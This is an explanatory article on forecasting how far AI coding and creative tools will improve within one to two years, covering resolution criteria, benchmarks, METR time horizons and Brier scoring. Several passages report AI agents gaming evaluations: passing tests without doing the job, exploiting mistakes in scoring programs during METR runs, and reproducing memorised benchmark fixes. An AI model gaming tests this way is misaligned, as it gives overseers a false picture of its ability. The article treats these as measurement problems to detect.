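# Forecasting how much AI coding and creative tools will improve in one to two years

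## What is being forecast and what makes the tools improve

AI coding and creative tools are programs that use instructions in ordinary language to write software or make images, video, music and prose. Companies release new versions every few months. Forecasting their improvement means estimating how good they will be at a later date and stating a probability for that estimate. Most people who want such a forecast want to know whether the tools will be substantially better in one or two years.

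Someone choosing a career wants to know whether the work will still be there. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, covers evidence up to late 2025. It found no effect of AI on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. A company that buys software plans over a shorter period. Anthropic has committed to keeping its strongest public model, Claude Fable 5.2, running until at least 9 November 2027, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). A firm that builds on it today may have to move to a successor within the forecast period.

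Product planners have to guess what the next model will do on its own. Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, cuts video generation price by 30%* (2026) reports that Google's video generator made clips of up to ten seconds in August 2026 and up to fifteen in November, so a tool for joining short clips became less useful within ten weeks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which rules that come too early may be useless or harmful, but waiting for firm evidence leaves people exposed.

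### Model, product and value

A forecaster first has to choose between forecasting the model, the product and the value to the user, because these can improve at quite different speeds. The model is the trained program that turns a request into code, a picture or a paragraph. The product is everything a company builds around the model, including the app, its access to files and its price. Value is what the user ends up with, such as hours saved or work that a client accepts.

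OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, the launch page for an image generator, attributes gains in quality, editing and speed to the model, and separately lists product features such as a drawing pad, flyer templates and comments pinned to an image. Some users will benefit more from the templates than from the better pictures, but tests of the model won't measure that benefit.

A better setup around a model can also raise test results without changing the model itself. In *VeriHarness* (2026), a model attempted each task several times, examined where its attempts disagreed, looked for evidence in its working environment and revised its answer. For each of the two models tested, average performance across five sets of tasks was more than six points higher than with a single attempt.

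A model can improve without becoming more useful to some of its users. The newsletter writer thezvi judges in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that, for most everyday purposes, Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Anthropic's cheaper Claude Opus 5.5, and recommends Fable 5.2 for tasks that are difficult, complex or long. Its release did almost nothing for someone who mainly tidies up emails, but it may have helped an engineer with a week-long problem a great deal.

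Value is even harder to quantify. In a later issue, thezvi reports that Eli Tyre built software over two months, spending 70 hours at the screen. Tyre had Fable estimate what the same work would have taken before, and the answer was at least 7,000 hours and $500,000. Both figures are the model's own estimates, and the $500,000 is a replacement cost. The programs are worth less than that to Tyre if he would never have paid that much for them.

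### How developers train a model and put it to work

Nearly all of these tools use deep learning, in which a program learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. The program is a network of simple calculating units, and the strengths of the connections between them, called weights, determine its output. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly when the output is wrong, repeating this over a vast number of examples.

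In pretraining, the first stage, developers feed the network enormous quantities of text, code, images or sound. A language model, for instance, learns to predict the next piece of a text, and in doing so picks up grammar, facts and programming languages. Results improve fairly regularly as developers increase the size of the model, the data and the computation, a pattern described by "scaling laws". *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) explains that all three have to grow in balance.

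Post-training then shapes and extends the abilities a model gained in pretraining. For coding, the most important form of post-training is reinforcement learning. The model tries tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), OpenAI's o1 and o3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 learned step-by-step reasoning this way, including how to back out of dead ends and check their own work.

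Extra computation helps after training too. A model can write out intermediate steps before it answers, or make several attempts and keep the best. Users wait longer and pay more for this, and companies now offer it as a setting, such as the "effort" levels in Anthropic's models. OpenAI's newer image generator, Images 2.6, has a "complexity" control that sets how much the model plans a scene before drawing it, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026). The six points in *VeriHarness* also took extra computation, because the model made several attempts.

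Up to about the start of 2025, most gains came from larger models and more data and computation in pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that gains since then have come increasingly from post-training and from computation at the time of use. A forecaster who tracks only model size will therefore miss much of what drives the gains.

Much of the recent progress in AI coding has been in agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a browser. A coding agent reads the files, writes code, runs it, and tries again if it gets an error.

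### Why code is easier to check than a story

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and here coding has a large advantage over creative work. Much of coding consists of verifiable tasks, meaning tasks whose result a program can check automatically. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a test of agents that must keep building on their own earlier code, gives a good idea of how such a check works. After each step a separate program takes a copy of the agent's work and runs tests on whatever the step was meant to add. In most cases it also repeats tests from earlier steps, so that the agent cannot pass by breaking what it built before. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Where the task is to make code faster, the reward is

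r = c × v

Here c is 1 if the outputs are still correct, v is 1 if the speed-up exceeds that of a reference solution, and each is 0 otherwise. Code that fails either condition scores 0.

The AI researcher Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, turns this into a general rule: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that help:

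- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at once;
- the result of the check follows real quality closely;
- the check can rank solutions by degree, and does more than pass or fail them.

Code with thorough tests has the first four, and averaging over many tests partly provides the fifth. A short story has hardly any of them. Readers disagree about it, a careful reading takes minutes, and good editors are scarce and sometimes judge the same story differently on a second reading. A film takes even longer to judge because somebody has to watch it.

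Wei supports his rule by pointing out that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and that most of those were easy to verify. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models.) This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Wei notes, benchmarks that are hard to verify seldom become popular, so there are few that could count against his rule.

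*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) offers firmer support by calculating how much quality improves when an imperfect judge picks the highest-scoring of a model's candidates. The expected gain in true quality is ρ times a perfect judge's gain, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality. In a simulation with 4,096 candidates and ρ = 0.5, the imperfect judge achieved 50.2% of the perfect judge's gain. By this calculation, a writing tool that drafted thousands of openings and relied on such a judge to choose one would lose about half the possible gain.

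Training a model against such a judge is riskier than using the judge only to choose among outputs. The same paper cites an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2023), who optimised a model against a fixed, learned judge. The judge's scores kept rising, while quality, by a trusted measure, rose and then fell.

Code has a milder version of the problem. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that tests only approximate what the user wanted. A model that becomes too capable for its tests may find ways to pass them without doing the job, so developers have to keep improving the tests along with the model. Creative tools still improve, because pretraining needs no checker and developers can collect people's choices between two outputs, though those choices are a slower and noisier signal than tests.

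Coding is also easier to measure because its results are easy to check, but even good benchmarks become less useful as models improve. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Lee (2026) gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When MMLU was released in 2020, the best model scored 43.9%, and GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, a much higher score is impossible without cheating. MMLU is now saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish one model from another. Flat scores on a saturated benchmark are therefore not evidence that progress has stopped.

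Scores on its harder successor, Humanity's Last Exam, are following the same pattern. Lee reports that the best score rose from 13.4% at the exam's release in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026. Fable 5.2 now scores 74.2%, but it used tools, so its score may not be strictly comparable.

### What the tools can do in late 2026

Coding is furthest ahead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scores 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark for coding agents, up from 32.4% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. On FrontierSWE v2, another benchmark for coding agents, Fable 5.2 scores 69.9% and Fable 5.1 scores 56.3%.

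Some of the work behind such scores is very large. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reports that the payments company Stripe used Fable 5, an earlier version, to make a change across a codebase of 50 million lines in a day. A team working by hand would have needed over two months. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 in November for a prototype operating system. The model directed more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days and produced a system that starts up on a laptop, with windows, a login screen and network drivers. Anthropic chose both examples for publication, so they are better evidence of the models' best work than of what a typical customer gets.

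Image and video tools are usually compared by preference rating, a score computed from many choices between two outputs shown side by side. The Chinese news site IT之家 summarizes these ratings from the voting platform Arena in its weekly *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). In the last full week of November, OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst led in images with 1430 points. The newer 2.6 version, entered at its medium setting, scored 1414, so a newer version does not guarantee pictures that people like more. OpenAI did make 2.6 faster and better at keeping characters and products consistent from one edit to the next.

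Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash led in video. It makes clips of up to 15 seconds with spoken dialogue, and users can then ask it to change the lighting or swap an object. At $0.07 per second, a full clip costs about a dollar. Google acknowledges that the model still struggles with fast sports and complex physics, Mediasat reports. Seedance 2.5, from China's ByteDance, makes 30-second clips with sound, according to The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model to top an AI*. A 90-minute film would need 180 such clips, all consistent with one another.

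In music, Suno released its v6 models in September. According to Suno's *Introducing v6* (2026), a user can have a gospel choir sing the chorus, or replace a single word of the lyrics, without changing the rest of the song. Songs can run to eight minutes. IlSoftware.it's *Suno lancia il primo modello AI musicale realizzato con il supporto dell'industria* (2026) reports on tests by the technology site The Verge. The reviewers found that v6 handled genres better but did not produce convincing imperfections when they asked for a monotone voice, out-of-tune instruments or an uneven rhythm.

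Prose draws the most complaints. thezvi says AI models are still "remarkably bad" at writing and quotes users who have tried using them for it. The journalist Kelsey Piper has been testing models on detective fiction and finds it very hard to get good prose from them. She reports that they do better when she asks them to predict the next scene of an obscure novel than when she asks them to write one. She rates OpenAI's Astra far ahead for such work, while the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks calls Google's Gemini 4 Neon great at writing. No existing test suite could settle which model writes better.

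Scores in Arena's general ranking, in which people vote on answers to their own questions, have barely changed either. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has 1503 points, and Fable 5.2, released in November, has 1502. But coding benchmarks show a wide gap even between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

### What one or two years can hold

New versions arrive quickly. Google updated its video model in late August and again on 5 November. OpenAI released Images 2.5 in September and 2.6 about two months later. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and two further versions by 9 November. That is about five releases a year in each line, so a two-year forecast would cover perhaps ten. TecAdmin lists eight models from four companies for the ten days from 9 to 18 November, although Google had already unveiled one of them, Gemini 4 Carbon, in late October.

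With so many releases, no single one should affect a forecast much. The leading model also changes. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 overtook Gemini 4 Carbon on a widely cited index of model ability within weeks of Carbon's launch. Forecasting how good the best available tool will be is therefore safer than forecasting which company will make it.

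The inputs behind the releases change more slowly. A factory for advanced chips takes several years to build and equip, so most of the factories that will supply AI developers through 2028 already exist or are under construction. The main research methods have also changed only every few years. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* dates the basic architecture and the discovery of scaling laws to 2017–2020, training on human feedback to 2022–2024, and reasoning through reinforcement learning to 2024–2026. If that pattern holds, a window of one or two years will contain at most one major change of method. This is the main reason to think that past rates of improvement can guide a forecast this short.

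A single change can still make a forecast wrong. One made in early 2024 from the growth of pretraining alone would have missed the reasoning models released later that year. The next change could come sooner than the last, since AI models now do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them.

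## Writing a question that can be settled

Two people could follow the same releases for two years and still disagree about the answer to "Will AI tools get much better?" A forecaster has to replace that question with one that has five parts: a baseline (how good the tools are now), a threshold (how good they would have to become), a date, a named source for the result, and a rule for odd cases. The resolution criterion is the rule, fixed in advance, for deciding the answer.

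Astral Codex Ten's prediction-market column, *Mantic Monday*, compares resolution criteria to small print. One market on whether Iran's Supreme Leader would be out of power also counted him as out if something prevented him from fulfilling his duties. The column gives the example of being stuck in an elevator for half an hour, which might count. AI questions have odd cases too, such as a record score from a model that nobody outside the company can use.

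### What "substantially" can mean

The threshold defines "substantially", and the simplest choice is a reduction in errors. But the same improvement can look larger or smaller depending on whether one counts successes or failures. When Claude Fable 5.2 raised the score on FrontierCode 2.0 from 32.4% to 49.1%, the share of tasks solved grew by about half, while the share failed shrank by only about a quarter. Near the top of the scale, a rise from 90% to 95% adds little to the successes but halves the failures, which matters a great deal to whoever has to find and fix them.

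A forecasting question can also be about the length of tasks AI can complete. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task it has a stated chance of completing, usually 50% or 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the AI spends.

The answer to a question can depend on the success rate it specifies. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026, on programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, the horizon will be years to decades at 50% reliability and hours or days at 90%. If so, a company that can run ten attempts and test them all would see enormous progress, far more than one that needs nearly every attempt to work.

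Time saved is closer to what most users care about. For a writer or video editor, it might be the minutes of editing before a client accepts the work. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI. *By what percentage will using AI slowdown/speedup developers*, a question on Manifold, where people bet play money, uses that figure as its baseline for METR's second study and is void if METR gives no comparable number.

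The answer to a question about AI speed-up depends heavily on the source used to settle it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites a METR study that put the speed-up at 1.04 to 1.2 times, and a survey of Anthropic's staff whose average answer was 4 times. METR thought its figure was too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. It also matters whether the question asks about speed or value. In a survey of AI users, METR (2026) asked about each separately, since people can finish more work without finishing more of the work their team wants.

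For creative work, a forecaster can use the AI's win rate against professionals, which is how often judges prefer the AI's work when they see it beside a professional's. At 50%, the judges prefer each equally often.

The last meaning is that a task goes from impossible to routine. "Routine" needs its own numerical threshold, such as nine successes in ten attempts at a lower price than a person would charge. Otherwise a single lucky result could settle the question.

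These readings can differ for the same tools. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, its coding agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks needing two to four hours of human work. But the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a similar split in METR's tests. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

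### A coding question in five steps

Suppose the vague question is "Will coding agents get much better at real work by the end of 2027?"

1. **Baseline.** "Real work" needs a measure. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.
2. **Threshold.** If "much better" means half as many failures, the failure rate has to fall from 65% to 32.5%, so the success rate has to reach 67.5%. A threshold of 95% might be out of reach for any agent. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adjusts OpenAI's figures because researchers may hand over some tasks that are ambiguous or unsolvable.
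3. **Date.** The month that OpenAI measures and the day it publishes are different, so the question has to fix both.
4. **Source.** OpenAI is the only possible source, and it is measuring itself. The question should state this openly.
5. **Odd cases.** Naam notes that OpenAI updated its method between its September and November reports. It could do so again, or stop publishing.

The result is longer, but two people who disagree about AI could both accept it:

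> Will OpenAI report that its agents completed at least 67.5% of research tasks needing four to eight hours of human work in October 2027? The baseline is 35% in October 2026. OpenAI must publish the figure by 31 December 2027. If it changes its method and recalculates the 2026 figure, the 2027 failure rate must be at most half the recalculated 2026 failure rate. If it publishes no comparable figure, the question is void.

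The answer would cover only research code at one company, so a firm that builds online shops should look for a measure closer to its own work. A second question that uses a different source would also be useful in case OpenAI stops reporting.

### A creative question

"Will AI be able to make real films?" is harder to make precise, because no program can check the result. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI, wrote two more precise versions for the end of 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. In the easier one, AI must make a four-minute video from a one-paragraph prompt, with at least two characters, a somewhat coherent plot and no glaring visual faults. Cotra was about 80% sure that AI would manage it. In the harder one, AI must make a film of more than ten minutes that she could not easily tell from a festival short. She was about 80% sure that AI would fail.

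Both versions specify the prompt, the length and the date, which is most of what is needed to settle the question, but neither has an independent judge. Cotra decides whether her own forecast came true, with help from friends where a test would cost too much. The wording also leaves open whether one good film in a hundred attempts would count.

The forecaster can repair the harder version by first replacing "hard to tell from a festival short" with a win rate. Using 20 films keeps a single lucky one from deciding the answer. Judges who do not know which film is which decide the result instead of the forecaster, and a spending limit excludes a film that costs as much as hiring a crew. Cotra's own limit is roughly what a person would charge for the same task, which could be a very large sum for a film.

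> Will judges prefer the AI film to the festival film in at least 40% of pairs in a test held in December 2027? Someone other than the forecaster picks 20 shorts of ten to fifteen minutes from the 2027 programme of a festival named in advance, and summarises each in a paragraph. A publicly available AI tool makes one film of similar length from each summary, for at most $1,000 and with no human editing. Ten judges, also named in advance, choose the better film in each pair. If a judge recognises a film, that choice does not count.

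This question still has no baseline. The forecaster can get one by running the same test now, with this year's festival shorts. If today's tools already win 35% of the pairs, a threshold of 40% is too low to define "substantially better".

### Common faults

A forecast's baseline can go out of date within weeks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The median expert forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, which was more than double the April baseline but only about 10% above the new result.

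The baseline and the result can also come from different testers. In a 2025 survey, AI Digest, a site that publishes explainers on AI, asked forecasters about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. According to *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by the research group Epoch AI, the starting score of about 25% came from OpenAI's own test of its model o3. Epoch's tests, which settled the question, gave o3 only 18.7%.

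Some thresholds are higher than the maximum possible score. On RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems in the same survey, the maximum average score is estimated at 1.82, and some participants forecast more than that. Faulty tasks lower the maximum further. METR (2026) gives the example of a test on which broken tasks prevent every model from scoring above 98%, so every model's estimated 99% time horizon would be zero.

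A threshold can also fall where the measure is too imprecise to settle the question. Understanding AI reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the answer to whether it exceeded 20 hours would have depended largely on noise. Estimates also depend on the curve used to calculate them. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) finds that, for recent models, other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

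Sources also stop reporting. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could manipulate people's beliefs. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that OpenAI dropped persuasion from its safety framework that April, which left the question without an answer. METR warns that it may skip some models, so a record may never appear in its data.

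The last common fault is that the forecaster also judges the outcome. Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* includes the statement "I will think that computer use has significantly improved since 2025", which traders put at 93%, so they are betting on the question writer's opinion. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) also leaves the grading to the people who made the forecasts. One forecast is that an agent that has spent a month working for customers will fail half as often on unfamiliar tasks, with the same underlying model. The threshold is clear, but the forecast doesn't name an agent, a set of tasks or a source.

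A panel of judges is better, provided everyone remembers that the forecast is of the panel's opinion. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists when most of them would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* records a correction to an earlier report, which had presented a forecast of this kind as the probability of the event itself.

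### The AI Digest questions for 2026

AI Digest repeated its survey for 2026 with the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* covers subjects including benchmark scores, revenues, the speed-up from AI and public opinion. Its questions are among the most carefully worded available, but they also show how hard it is to anticipate everything.

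The best-written question concerns the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for general model ability that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* reproduces the question's criteria. The answer is the highest score that Epoch reports as of 31 December 2026. If Epoch revises its method, the latest official scores apply. If the meaning of the scores changes, the judge may adjust them or declare the result ambiguous.

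Further rules limit which systems count. An AI's computation may not cost more than a person's wages for the same task. The AI may not use a program to pick the best of its attempts if that would be unfair to the humans it is compared with. If a model had seen the test material in training and benefited substantially, the judge adjusts or disqualifies its score. Applying the cost rule strictly would require estimating human wages for every question on 37 benchmarks, so much depends on the judge, Eli Lifland. He also works at the AI Futures Project, whose staff take part. He stayed anonymous on the 2025 survey's leaderboard because he was settling the questions, but an outside judge would have been better.

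The question on METR's time horizon is weaker. It asks for the doubling time, the time in which the horizon doubles. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* explains the calculation: take the models that set a record in the 12 months up to the latest record, fit a straight line to the logarithm of their horizons against their release dates, and compute

doubling time = ln 2 / slope

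This rule uses more data than a single record, which is sensible when each measurement is noisy. But several people in the comments misunderstood it. One expected the horizon to grow from 4 hours 49 minutes to 19 hours by the end of the year, and calculated a doubling time of under three months. That growth is a factor of 3.94, or almost two doublings in a year, so the doubling time would be about six months. Even that is approximate, because the fitted line depends on when the records arrive during the year. The rule also works badly when no new results are published. If METR had published nothing after Claude Opus 4.6 in February, the question would have settled at 3.7 months, based mostly on models from 2025.

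METR has kept publishing, but it has changed the test. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) provided another update, which Newsroom America says adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. The survey accepts a new set of tasks only if it is a clear successor of comparable difficulty, so Lifland will have to decide whether the November set qualifies.

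### Percentiles and the Brier score

A forecast for a yes-or-no question needs only one probability. When the answer is a quantity, a single number doesn't show how sure the forecaster is, so a good forecast gives percentiles. If the 20th percentile is 15 hours, the forecaster sees a 20% chance that the result will be below 15 hours. Cotra gave that 20th percentile for METR's longest 50% time horizon in 2026, with a median (the 50th percentile) of 24 hours. Her 80th percentile was too long for METR to measure well, but probably about 40 hours. She therefore put a 60% chance on a result between 15 and about 40 hours. A forecaster with the same median but 20th and 80th percentiles of 22 and 26 hours would be claiming far more certainty.

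A series of yes-or-no questions gives the same information. In Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026*, traders at one point put 53% on more than 20 hours and 45% on more than 21, so their median was between 20 and 21 hours. They also put 79% on more than 14 hours and 14% on more than 40, which implies a 65% chance of a result between 14 and 40 hours, much like Cotra's forecast.

For yes-or-no questions, the usual grade is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A 70% forecast scores:

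- if the event happens, (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09
- if it does not, (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

The Brier score penalizes exaggeration. Someone who believes the chance is 70% and says so expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 90% instead worsens the expected score to 0.25, the same as always saying 50%.

It takes dozens of settled questions to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one. Cotra gave about 80% to each of five things she expected AI to be able to do by the end of 2026. Her average Brier score, where lower is better, will be 0.04 if all five come true, 0.16 if four do, and 0.28 if three do. Even if 80% is exactly right for each and the five are independent, there is about a one-in-four chance that three or fewer will come true.

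## Measuring coding ability and its past rate of improvement

Once a question has a baseline and a threshold, the forecaster needs to know how fast the tools have been improving. Measuring this requires a series of results from old and new models tested in the same way. Coding has three such series: scores on fixed benchmarks, METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### SWE-bench Verified and its successors

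For about two years, the most commonly cited score for AI coding came from SWE-bench Verified, a shorter version of the SWE-bench benchmark that a Princeton-led group released in 2023. Each task comes from the history of an open-source Python project. The model receives a bug report and the project's code from before a programmer fixed the bug, and has to fix the bug itself. A program then runs tests that the model has not seen. Tests that failed before the programmer's fix must now pass, and tests that already passed must still pass.

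The best model in 2023, Claude 2, solved about 2% of the original tasks. Many of those tasks were unfair because the tests checked for something the bug report left out. In August 2024 OpenAI had software developers check the tasks and released the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33% of these. In a reply to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, Aaron Staley put the best score at about 64% in April 2025 and 75% that August. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 81% in November 2025, and Anthropic reported 94% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

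Success rates bunch together as they approach 100%, so the ratio of solved to failed tasks shows progress more clearly. That ratio was 0.5 in August 2024, 3 in August 2025, about 4 in November 2025 and about 15 in April 2026. Progress seems to have slowed in late 2025 and then sped up sharply.

Faults in the benchmark may explain some of that pattern. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59% of them, about 82 tasks or a sixth of the benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. A programmer who fixed every bug correctly but never guessed the unstated details that the faulty tests check for would score about 84%, so a model has to match some of those details to score much higher.

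A model can score well by having already seen the answers, because the projects are public and the original fixes can end up in training data. OpenAI found that leading models from three companies could reproduce the original fix, or specific details of the task, for some of the problems. A score of 94% therefore reflects both skill and memory, and nobody outside the companies can work out how much of each.

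OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from the data company Scale AI with longer tasks and some private code. Anthropic kept reporting both. Scores rose even faster on SWE-bench Pro than on its predecessor. The best models solved about 23% of it at its release in September 2025, and Mythos Preview solved 78% seven months later. As of November 2026, models have more room to improve on FrontierCode 2.0 and FrontierSWE v2, where Fable 5.2 scores 49.1% and 69.9%.

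Each time a new benchmark replaces an old one, the record of progress starts over. The scores can't be combined into one long trend, because nobody can say whether going from 32% to 49% on FrontierCode 2.0 is a bigger improvement than going from 64% to 75% on SWE-bench Verified.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR avoids this problem by measuring a task's difficulty as the time a human needs to complete it. That unit doesn't change from year to year, so a new set of harder tasks can extend the old series, at least in principle. The tasks in its current public set, Time Horizon 1.1, range from looking up a fact to jobs that take an expert more than a day. Most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program scores them all.

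To measure how long a task takes people, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them the same instructions as the AI, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task is two hours long. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count about four human attempts per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's estimate instead.

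Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR bases its results on a tiny and biased sample of its own peers. The sample is certainly small, but for a forecast it matters mainly whether the errors change the trend. If every human time were double its true value, every horizon would be doubled too, and the doubling time would stay the same.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Witkin's objection is therefore a good reason to distrust a statement such as "this model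 can do five-hour tasks", but a weaker reason to distrust the rate of growth.

The measured growth rate could still be too low if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. They would have finished those tasks faster than the others would have, so the long tasks would look shorter than they should and the horizons of recent models would be too low. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

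METR thinks its times are probably too long for another reason. The people it hires have never seen the project before, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. Someone who has worked on the code for years might need far less time.

METR first tries a new model on a small practice set to choose the software that gives it tools and to fix faults in the setup. It then runs the resulting agent six times on each task in a separate test set. The testing system can affect the result. When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, it ran the same tasks on two systems, and GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes on one and 6.0 minutes on the other. For most models, the difference was within the noise.

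An agent can also pass by cheating, for example by exploiting a mistake in the scoring program. METR looks for cheating in the runs by using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review anything suspicious before changing a score. For version 1.1, it also removed or rewrote tasks that made cheating easy. These measures probably catch much of the cheating, but a trick that no reviewer notices still counts as a success, which would inflate the scores of the models that are best at finding tricks.

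An agent with a 50% success rate may consistently complete some tasks and consistently fail others. Over the six runs, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian find the same pattern across METR's data. All of a model's runs on a task have the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. An agent that has failed a task is therefore less likely to succeed on a second attempt than its overall success rate implies.

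**Fitting the curve.** METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks to nearly 0% on very long ones. If p is the chance of success and t is the length of the task in minutes, the equation is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The fit chooses α, which is higher for more capable models, and β, which sets how sharply success drops each time the task gets twice as long. At 50% the left side is zero, so

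50% horizon = 2^(α/β)

At 80% the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39, so

80% horizon = 2^((α − 1.39)/β)

A hypothetical model with α = 5.6 and β = 0.7 has a 50% horizon of 2⁸ = 256 minutes, a little over four hours, and an 80% horizon of about 65 minutes. On the same curve, its chance of success is 90% on a half-hour task and 21% on a 16-hour one.

The gap between the two horizons depends only on β and can be very large. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. GPT-5, released three months earlier, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. The 50% horizon more than doubled between the two models, but someone who needed four successes in five saw almost no progress.

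Marcus's main complaint in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* is that a 50% success rate is a low bar and the chart doesn't show whether models are reliable. METR replies that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, so it expects higher success rates to follow them. Later results support METR on the 80% trend. Its 80% figure for Mythos Preview in May 2026 was 3.1 hours, about seven times the figure for Opus 4.5 half a year earlier, though METR had changed its tasks in between. There is no trend to check at 95% or 99%, because METR would need many more tasks, most of them very short, to measure one.

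### The shortage of long tasks

A good estimate of a model's time horizon needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. By early 2026 METR was running out of tasks that models couldn't do. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The set had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few clear failures, the data can't rule out a very long horizon.

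Lee reports that METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy" at the time. Cotra doesn't take the 12 hours literally either, but she still concluded that her median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026 was much too conservative. The lower end of the interval, 5.3 hours, isn't enough to justify that conclusion, because METR had already measured about the same for Opus 4.5. Cotra also relies on other evidence, such as agents that wrote a web browser or a compiler, which would take a person weeks or months.

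Thin data also caused problems for shorter tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set had only six tasks of two to four hours, most of them from cybersecurity contests. A company could lengthen its model's measured horizon by training it on such contests, without making it much better at ordinary programming. The essay suggests that Anthropic's caution about hacking skills may have shortened the measured horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved none of the six.

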